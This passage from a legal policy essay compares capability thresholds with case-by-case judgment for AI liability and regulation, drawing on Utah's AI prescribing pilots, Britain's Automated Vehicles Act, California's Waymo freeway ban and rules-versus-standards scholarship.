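| Examination | A study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its top diagnosis in 81% |
| Supervised practice | Physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy gets them, and for the next 1,000 afterward |
| Character review | The company must have the expertise and money to run the system responsibly |
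| Limited scope | Renewals of about 190 listed drugs, with no controlled substances |
| Continuing duties | Monthly reports, and review of 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Discipline | The state can end the agreement at any time |
| Insurance | Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI |

The examination is the weakest part. Doctronic's chief executive co-wrote the study, which tested diagnosis and treatment in urgent care. That is different work from deciding whether a patient should stay on a blood pressure drug. The agreement relies more on supervised practice. This has three phases, with measures such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but the proposal doesn't set a minimum rate, and supervision loosens after a certain number of patients regardless of the results.

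In October 2026, Utah approved a later pilot that goes further by letting an AI from Nolla Health write *new* prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that physician review again has three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

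These numbers can reveal common errors but not rare ones. If a system seriously harms a share $p$ of its patients, the chance that $n$ patients in a row come to no serious harm is

$$(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 1 in 1,000 and $n$ at 500, this is about 61%, so a system with that flaw would probably get through both early stages with a clean record, even if physicians noticed every injury. Such a record may be enough for acne, because the AI can choose only from a short list of drugs that patients put on their skin. It would be a poor basis for letting an AI start patients on blood thinners.

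Nolla is the main party a harmed patient could sue. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring, operating and maintaining the service. Nolla cannot use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. Patients who suffer physical harm keep their legal remedies, except where the agreement waives a law. Utah also declares that it does not endorse the product, which makes it harder for Nolla to present the state's permission as proof of safety.

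The agreement doesn't say what a patient would have to prove. "Fully responsible" probably describes Nolla's duty to run the service properly rather than a promise to pay for every injury. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law scholar Michelle Mello says that courts haven't worked out liability for AI prescribing, mostly because the question hasn't been brought to them. A patient might sue for negligence or for a defective product, and it isn't clear whether a court would compare the AI with a careful doctor or with other software.

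The Doctronic agreement preserves the remedies of anyone the AI harms, but the state's licensing division promises not to pursue the company for unlicensed practice if it keeps to the terms. The division also gives up some disciplinary powers over a doctor who only lends his name to the renewals. Utah has therefore changed who may prescribe without reducing the company's potential liability. Medical licensing also separates permission to practice from liability for harm.

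Doctors have objected to the Doctronic pilot anyway. On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter complaining that the board had learned of the agreement late (Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026)). They strongly recommended suspending it, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Bressman, who wants to license clinical AI, also criticized Utah's approach that month in an essay subtitled "A Flawed Regulatory Playbook" (Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*).

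### Britain's self-driving test

UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) is the clearest example of a law in which a finding of capability shifts responsibility. A car passes the self-driving test if its maker intends one of its features to drive autonomously and the car can do so "safely and legally". Driving is autonomous only if no person is controlling the car or watching the road in order to step in immediately. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The transport secretary applies the test to particular places and conditions, so a car might pass on motorways in dry weather and fail on city streets in snow.

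The secretary must first publish safety principles and get both houses of Parliament to approve them. The principles must aim to make the cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

If a car passes, the secretary can authorize it and must specify where and when its self-driving feature may operate. A company then becomes the car's "authorized self-driving entity", with general responsibility for keeping the car up to the standard. The company must be of good repute and good financial standing. If an authorized car commits a traffic offense, the secretary can fine the company, order it to compensate other road users, or suspend the authorization. The secretary can also suspend the authorization on suspicion while investigating.

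The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who can't be convicted for the way the car drives itself. This immunity covers only criminal offenses. She remains responsible for things other than the driving, such as paying tolls, and has to be ready to take over if the car signals her to.

A separate law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, deals with compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victims first, and they don't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, which might be the manufacturer.

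Under the 2024 Act, a company commits a crime if it gives officials false safety information or withholds information it has to provide. If the information would have revealed a heightened risk of a certain type of crash, and a crash of that type kills or seriously injures someone, the maximum sentence is 14 years. Regulations may also require the company to name an individual who shares responsibility for its information. These are much stronger deterrents than the fines in California's AI law. But a company that never ran a test has no result to withhold, so regulations also have to specify which tests it must run.

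Most of this system has not yet been put into practice. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, and in 2025 the government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with small trials of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026. UK Parliament's updated text of the Act still marks some provisions as not yet in force. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act* calls the Act "light on detail" and notes that it needs many further regulations. The Act shows how a legislature can write such a rule, but there is no record yet of how well the rule works.

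### One crash, before and after a handover

Responsibility is hardest to assign when the car hands control back to the driver. Suppose Ruth is reading while her authorized car drives itself on a motorway. The authorization doesn't cover heavy rain, so when it approaches, the car alerts her that she must take over within 10 seconds. At some point, the car hits a van.

| When the car hits the van | Can a court convict Ruth for the driving? | What the van driver must show to be paid |
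|---|---|---|
| A minute before the demand | No | That Ruth's car caused the crash while driving itself |
| 5 seconds after the demand | No, because she still has time | The same |
| 15 seconds after the demand, with Ruth still reading | Possibly, unless the crash happened because the car failed to deal safely with her lack of response | Probably the same |
| 15 seconds after the demand, with Ruth steering carelessly | Yes | That Ruth was careless |

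In the third case, Ruth's immunity has run out. But Parliament also wanted cars that can handle an unresponsive driver, for example by slowing down and stopping. If Ruth produces enough evidence that her car failed to do this, prosecutors must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. If she takes control two seconds before a crash that the car has made unavoidable, she keeps her protection as long as she drives as well as a careful and competent driver could.

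Ruth normally has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that her 10 seconds had not run out. The evidence will be in the car's records, which the company may hold. Requiring her to prove this is fair only if regulations make the company share those records.

The van driver's claim is simpler, because the insurer probably pays him while the car is driving itself, whether Ruth had 5 seconds left or none. Whether her time had run out matters mainly for her criminal liability and for who reimburses the insurer. This arrangement works well for a threshold that people may cross in seconds, because the victim doesn't have to know exactly when they crossed it.

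If the secretary suspends the authorization overnight and Ruth couldn't reasonably have known, she keeps her immunity on the drive to work. An AI law could similarly protect a hospital that relied on a model whose approval a regulator had just withdrawn.

### Waymo on city streets and freeways

Waymo's robotaxis have produced far more evidence than Utah's pilot programs. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026). Although Waymo did the analysis itself, small choices of method would be unlikely to produce such a large difference.

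The evidence on deaths is thinner, because fatal crashes are so rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organization RAND calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. With 95% confidence and a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance is

$$\frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

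Waymo's cars had driven about that far by mid-2026, but they have been in a few fatal crashes. In one, another driver sped into a line of stopped cars that included a Waymo. Each death, whoever caused it, raises the mileage needed to reach the same conclusion.

Self-driving cars can also be safer than human drivers on average but more dangerous on one kind of road. For example, a company's cars might drive 95 million miles in cities and 5 million on freeways. If humans had 4 injury crashes per million miles in cities and 1 per million on freeways, they would have 385 over the same distance. If the company's cars had 80% fewer crashes than humans in cities (76) but twice as many on freeways (10), their total of 86 would still be 78% below the human figure.

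California's Department of Motor Vehicles acted on this kind of difference on November 11, 2026, when it barred Waymo from freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 and that another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo replied that nobody was hurt in the Highway 101 incidents and that its cars hadn't hit anything.

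The department added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit but still allowed the company to drive on city streets. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second halt to freeway rides in 2026. Waymo also paused its freeway service in other states. According to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), the restriction covers driverless testing as well, so any new freeway tests in California will probably need a human behind the wheel.

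The department's decision was sensible even though Waymo's overall record is excellent, because a regulator should act before a construction worker is killed. It also shows that a regulator can change a permit after release without a new statute. But the ban changed only where Waymo may drive and left liability as it was, so an injured pedestrian would have had the same claim against Waymo on November 12 as on November 10.

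### What general-purpose models lack

Officials can judge a driving system because it has one bounded task. They can list the roads, speeds and weather it will meet and allow only some of them. A general-purpose model might write poems, tax returns and computer worms. A regulator could limit it to certain uses, as Utah does, but the approval would then cover only those uses.

Driving also has a human baseline. Parliament could ask for cars as safe as a careful and competent driver because courts have described that person for a century and insurers know roughly how often real drivers crash. No similar figure exists for how often careful and competent experts accidentally help strangers build weapons. Without such a figure, it would be hard to set the acceptable level of risk that Koessler and colleagues prefer as a starting point.

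The third advantage is that driving failures happen often enough to measure. Police and insurers record crashes, and odometers record miles, so anyone with both can calculate a crash rate. Less serious failures, such as driving into a construction zone, are visible from the roadside and give an early warning. A developer that runs its own AI model can count conversations, but it often won't learn that a user acted on bad advice or used good advice for a crime. If people have downloaded the model, the developer can't count their conversations either. The worst failures may not have happened yet, so no one can calculate their rate.

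Some uses of general-purpose models have all three advantages. Renewing a prescription, for example, is a bounded task, doctors provide a baseline, and pharmacists and reviewing physicians can count the errors. A state could authorize a model for that work, name the company responsible for it and withdraw permission when errors rise. But the state would not learn from those renewals whether the same model could write a computer worm for another customer.

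## Fixed thresholds compared with case-by-case judgment

Nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model might do. A legislature can set a capability threshold anyway, or it can leave regulators, judges and juries to assess each model on its own facts. The Line premise in the argument for capability triggers is that a threshold works better than case-by-case assessment.

### Rules and standards

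Legal scholars call a command a rule if lawmakers settle its content in advance ("don't drive above 60 miles per hour") and a standard if somebody works out afterward what it required ("don't drive at an unsafe speed"). A capability threshold is a rule, and the duty of reasonable care is a standard.

Every rule gives the wrong answer in some cases because, as the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explains in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), a rule generalizes and people follow it even where the generalization fails. A restaurant that bans dogs so that diners can eat in peace turns away a quiet guide dog but still admits a screaming child. The ban can still be sensible if the owner doesn't trust the waiters to judge each guest. Similarly, a threshold of 50% on a hacking test covers a research model that scores above it but never leaves the laboratory, and misses a model that scores 45% and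 has millions of users.

Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually cost more to write, whereas standards tend to cost more for people to interpret and for courts to apply. If a rule costs $R$ more to write than a standard and saves $s$ each time somebody applies it, it is cheaper overall once people have applied it more than $R/s$ times. A speed limit easily meets this condition because millions of drivers apply it every day.

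A capability threshold for damages might not be used often enough to justify its cost. Suppose a hacking test costs 30 million dollars to design and validate, and saves 2 million dollars of expert evidence in each lawsuit. The threshold pays for itself after 15 lawsuits, but if the test goes out of date in 18 months, all 15 have to come within that time. Catastrophes are rare, and few companies could cause one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimated that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. A threshold that triggers a duty before release would get more use, because developers would have to check every new model against it, not just the few that end up in court.

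Kaplow adds that people are more likely to obey the law if they can find out cheaply what it requires. This advantage of rules is smaller for OpenAI or Google, which can pay lawyers to predict what a court would call reasonable, than for a start-up that adapts someone else's model. Yet legislatures usually try to exempt start-ups from frontier AI laws. A fixed rule does have an advantage against large developers, which know much better than a court what their safeguards cost. Under a standard, they can exaggerate the cost to make a missing safeguard look reasonable.

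The size of the possible harm is a better argument for deciding in advance. If a jury decides what reasonable care required only after thousands of people have died, its decision can't protect them, and the developer may not be able to pay damages. But deciding before release doesn't require a fixed threshold, because an agency could review each model individually, as the British transport secretary does with self-driving cars.

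Detailed rules are risky because AI changes quickly. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles, such as a requirement that frontier AI be safe and secure, and adding specific rules as knowledge improves. The paper assumes, among other things, that the risks are poorly understood, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. It accepts that more rules might be preferable if these assumptions are wrong.

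Some of the assumptions have weakened since 2024 because leading developers now routinely test for the same few dangers. But the risks and the companies' own thresholds still change quickly. Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers' incentives conflict with the public interest, so they want regulators and outside experts to closely monitor how developers apply the principles. State laws have adopted the recommended flexibility more fully than the recommended supervision. California, for example, has no agency that regularly judges whether developers' thresholds are adequate.

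### Small differences with large consequences

Arkansas can add ten years to the sentence of someone who sells drugs within 1,000 feet of a school. A dealer 999 feet away faces them, but one 1,001 feet away does not. In *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, the law professor Adam Kolber (2016) calls laws like this "bumpy" because a small change in the facts usually makes no difference but at one point makes an enormous one. In a "smooth" law, small changes in the facts have small effects. For example, a speeding fine of 10 dollars for each mile per hour over the limit is much smoother than a flat fine of 100 dollars.

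Kolber's objection fits AI well, because danger does not jump when a model's test score reaches 50%. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also notes that most risks vary continuously while thresholds have sharp boundaries. Suppose a state makes developers strictly liable for harm from models that score above 50%, and a worm created with a model does $20 million of damage. The developer owes the full amount if the model scored 51%, but if it scored 49%, the victims get nothing unless they can prove carelessness. Yet on a test with 100 tasks, a two-point difference is well within sampling error.

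Settlements would soften this only a little. If the two sides disputed whether the score was 49% or 51% and thought each equally likely, they might settle for about half the damages. But Kolber points out that plea bargains in criminal cases reflect doubt about the facts. A dealer who can prove he stood 1,005 feet from the school has no reason to accept a longer sentence. Similarly, a developer with an undisputed score of 49% has no reason to pay.

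Case-by-case judgment doesn't remove the jump in liability, because liability can rise as abruptly under a standard as under a rule. *Line Drawing in the Dark* (Kolber, 2021) uses negligence as an example. A defendant who takes slightly more risk owes nothing until the risk becomes unreasonable, and then owes full compensation. But this jump has a justification that a capability threshold lacks, because a developer can avoid negligence by adding a reasonable filter, which makes everyone safer. A developer can get below a capability threshold by making the model less useful or arranging a weaker test, and it then owes nothing extra even if it adds no safeguards.

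A legislature could instead make the developer's share of strict liability rise steadily with the score, for example from nothing at 30% to all of the damage at 70%. A one-point error would then change the developer's liability by 2.5% of the damage, which in the worm case is 500,000 dollars instead of 20 million. Victims could still try to recover the rest by proving carelessness. Tort law has made a similar change before. Many American states used to deny compensation to victims who were even slightly careless themselves, and most now reduce it in proportion to the victim's share of the fault.

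Smoothing has drawbacks too, as Kolber accepts. A court has to find the exact score, not just which side of the threshold it falls on. People may get less notice of what they will owe, and judges with more discretion may use it in biased ways. The sliding scale would also spread the incentive to game the test beyond developers near the threshold. If the worm strikes, a developer whose model scores 65% saves 2.5 million dollars by having hidden five points, which would gain it nothing under a single threshold.

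Katz and Sandroni (2021) raise a deeper objection in *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality*, replying to Kolber that borderline cases often can't be ranked. They borrow an example about what counts as a crowd. A thousand people scattered across Hyde Park and six angry people shouting outside a government building are both borderline, and adding a seventh angry person doesn't settle which is the better example of a crowd, because number and density are different things.

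Hacking ability also has several parts. Suppose one model scores 80% on finding flaws and 20% on avoiding detection, and another scores 50% on both. With equal weights, each averages 50%. If finding flaws counts for 60% of the total, the first model scores 56%. If it counts for only 40%, the first model scores 44%. The choice of weights would therefore change a developer's share of the damage by 30 percentage points. This is a strong objection to making damages depend on every point of the score. It also applies to a single threshold, since the weights determine whether a 50% threshold covers the first model. The objection is weakest for a few broad categories, because most models will fall in the same category under any sensible weighting.

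### When a test result should impose a duty

Any threshold will produce false alarms and misses, and the earlier formula for comparing legal effects also gives lawmakers a way to trade one against the other. Let $p$ now be the chance that a model is dangerous, $F$ the cost of imposing a duty on a harmless model (a false alarm), and $M$ the cost of failing to impose it on a dangerous one (a miss). The duty is worth imposing when

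$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

The following numbers are only illustrative. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is $1/21$, or about 4.8%, so the duty can make sense even for a model that is probably harmless. The table compares two versions of the test from the earlier immunity example, where 100 of every 1,000 models were dangerous. The original version misjudges 10% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. With weak elicitation, the test catches only half of the dangerous models.

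| | Well-run test | Weak elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 90 | 50 |
| Dangerous models cleared | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless models flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless models cleared | 810 | 810 |
| Chance of danger after a positive result | 50% | 36% |
| Chance of danger after a negative result | 1.2% | 5.8% |

If the test is well run, the law should impose the duty after a positive result and lift it after a negative one. If elicitation is weak, a positive result still justifies imposing the duty, but a negative result doesn't justify lifting it, because the remaining chance of danger is 5.8%, which is above the cutoff.

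Relying on the weak test to lift the duty would be worse than not testing and imposing the duty on all 1,000 models. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of loss and a miss as 20, imposing the duty on every model produces a loss of 900 units. Following the well-run test produces a loss of 290 (90 false alarms and 10 misses), while following the weak test produces a loss of 1,090 (90 false alarms and 50 misses). On these figures, a test has to catch about 60% of dangerous models before a negative result can justify lifting the duty.

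In this example the duty should also apply to untested models, since 10% of them are dangerous and the cutoff is 4.8%. A test can therefore change the outcome only by releasing a model from the duty. If just 2% of models were dangerous, the duty would not apply by default, but a test result could impose it. Even the weak test could do this. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 10 of the 20 dangerous ones and 98 of the 980 harmless ones, so a flagged model would have a 9% chance of being dangerous, which is above the cutoff.

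The right cutoff also depends on how much harm the duty prevents. If the required safeguards prevent only half the harm, a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm instead of 20 times, and the cutoff rises to about 9%. A negative result from the weak test would then be enough to lift the duty. If a legal consequence is so heavy that a false alarm is as bad as a miss, the cutoff is 50%. A positive result from the well-run test barely reaches that cutoff, and one from the weak test falls short. The same positive result could therefore justify requiring a filter without justifying strict liability.

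*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses the same rule to work out how many tests a model must pass before release. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe, it must pass at least 915 tests without a failure when the harmful behavior occurs at a rate of 1 in 100. The minimum rises to 9,204 tests at a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 at 1 in 10,000. Under current practice, evaluators can easily run 915 tests but not 92,097.

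Nobody knows what share of frontier models is dangerous, and how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to flag a safe one is partly a value judgment. Lawmakers can't avoid these questions by choosing a round number such as 50%, because any threshold implies some answer to them. If they publish their estimates, others can at least dispute them and update the threshold when the evidence changes.

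### Five designs

The table shows the five main ways a legislature can combine fixed thresholds with case-by-case judgment. It gives a natural version of each, though a statute could give thresholds and judgment different roles.

| Design | Who decides | Who has to prove what | How the line moves | What people can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | The legislature or an agency sets the line, and testers produce the score | The developer has to show that the score is wrong | A new statute or regulation | The measurement, but not whether the line suits this model |
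| Graduated duties | An agency puts each model in a tier | The agency has to justify a heavier tier | The agency can move one boundary at a time | The choice of tier |
| Compute filter, then tests | The developer reports its compute, and a regulator judges the tests | Above the filter, the developer has to rule out the ability | The regulator updates the filter and the tests separately | The compute count, and then the test result |
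| Presumption open to rebuttal | A judge or jury | The victim proves the score, and the developer then has to disprove what the law presumes | The legislature moves the threshold, and courts refine what counts as a rebuttal | The judgment, in a higher court |
| Reasonable care, with thresholds as evidence | Usually a jury | The victim has to prove carelessness | Verdicts and industry practice change gradually | Mainly legal errors, since higher courts seldom overturn a jury's view of the facts |

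A *single line* is the easiest design to apply, and it works best when crossing the line has minor consequences, such as having to file a report. Its main weakness is that it goes out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, argues that any legal threshold must be open to change. The law can use a moving threshold, like the one for compute described earlier, or officials can update a fixed number. Heim and Koessler suggest that US officials check at least every couple of months whether the compute number needs changing. It isn't always obvious which way to move a threshold, because better attack tools are a reason to lower it and better defenses are a reason to raise it.

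Appeals also have to be fast. If a court takes two years to decide that a tester made a mistake, the model will probably be obsolete. A second test by a different team within 30 days would be more useful, as long as the duty stays in force in the meantime. Otherwise, a developer could appeal every result just to delay it.

Before any harm occurs, usually only developers will appeal a test result. A developer whose harmless model failed has a strong reason to appeal. Nobody has as strong a reason to challenge a dangerous model's pass, because its future victims don't know who they are. Appeals will therefore correct false alarms much more often than misses, even though a miss may be 20 times as harmful. A legislature could reduce this imbalance by letting independent scientists demand a retest, much as the EU's scientific panel can alert the Commission to a risky model that falls below the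 compute threshold.

Graduated duties make the jump in obligations at each threshold smaller. A model might need a public report at one level, outside testing at the next, and government approval above that. The forum post *brackets are a bad way to regulate* argues that brackets only partly solve the problem. Under US federal law, for example, trafficking 499 grams of cocaine carries no mandatory minimum sentence, while 500 grams carries five years and 5 kilograms carries ten. Adding more brackets makes each jump smaller but the regulations longer and harder to understand. The post argues for a mathematical function that links the penalty directly to the amount.

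A function would work for fees, fines or the amount of insurance a developer has to buy. It wouldn't work for most safety duties, since a company either hires an auditor or doesn't. A few tiers are probably the best that lawmakers can do for those duties. Koessler and colleagues report that British nuclear regulation treats a yearly risk of killing a member of the public as "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in 1,000,000. Between those limits, operators have to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, a standard that requires case-by-case judgment. An AI law could likewise require specific safeguards above a high score, require nothing extra below a low one, and leave the models in between to a regulator's judgment.

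A *compute filter followed by tests* fits Heim and Koessler's principle that a cruder measure should trigger cheaper and less final duties. They compare it to the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments, in which officials first check whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level and investigate thoroughly only if it does. A filter saves money because regulators avoid testing thousands of weak models, but a dangerous model that falls below the threshold is never tested. *Beyond Training* (2026) likewise accepts compute thresholds as a useful first screen but not as complete oversight. The threshold should therefore be low enough to catch some harmless models, and an agency should be able to bring in a model that falls below it, as the EU already can.

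This design also fits the illustrative numbers best. If a tenth of the models above the filter are dangerous, the duty should apply until a strong test lifts it. Heim and Koessler would not extend this approach to tort or criminal law, which they think shouldn't depend on compute thresholds at all.

A *presumption open to rebuttal* lets a court correct for a bad threshold in an individual case. The EU already allows this kind of correction when a provider contests its model's classification. In the worm case, the developer might answer a high score by showing that the test used tools its customers never had. Such arguments make each case more expensive than it would be under a fixed rule. The presumption should also apply only against the developer, because a low score from a test with weak elicitation is too little evidence to shift the burden of proof to the victims.

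Finally, a *reasonable-care standard* lets jurors consider all the circumstances, including how the developer released the model and what safeguards it used, but what the standard requires is uncertain. Kolber compares jurors to people asked which of 100 women, lined up by height, are "tall" without being told whether that means tall enough to reach a shelf or to play professional basketball. Jurors in an AI case would have to decide how much testing was reasonable, probably without ever having seen another company's tests. Published thresholds could give them a point of comparison, and they could disregard a threshold that no longer made sense, which a fixed rule would not allow.

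However, they would need to know what the threshold was for. Kolber warns judges against borrowing a threshold from another state where crossing it has different consequences, just as one family's rules for grounding a child for a day are a poor guide to when another family should ground a child for a month. The same caution applies to company thresholds. A jury could reasonably ask why a developer whose model reached OpenAI's High level added no safeguards, but OpenAI didn't design that level to determine who should pay for the damage.
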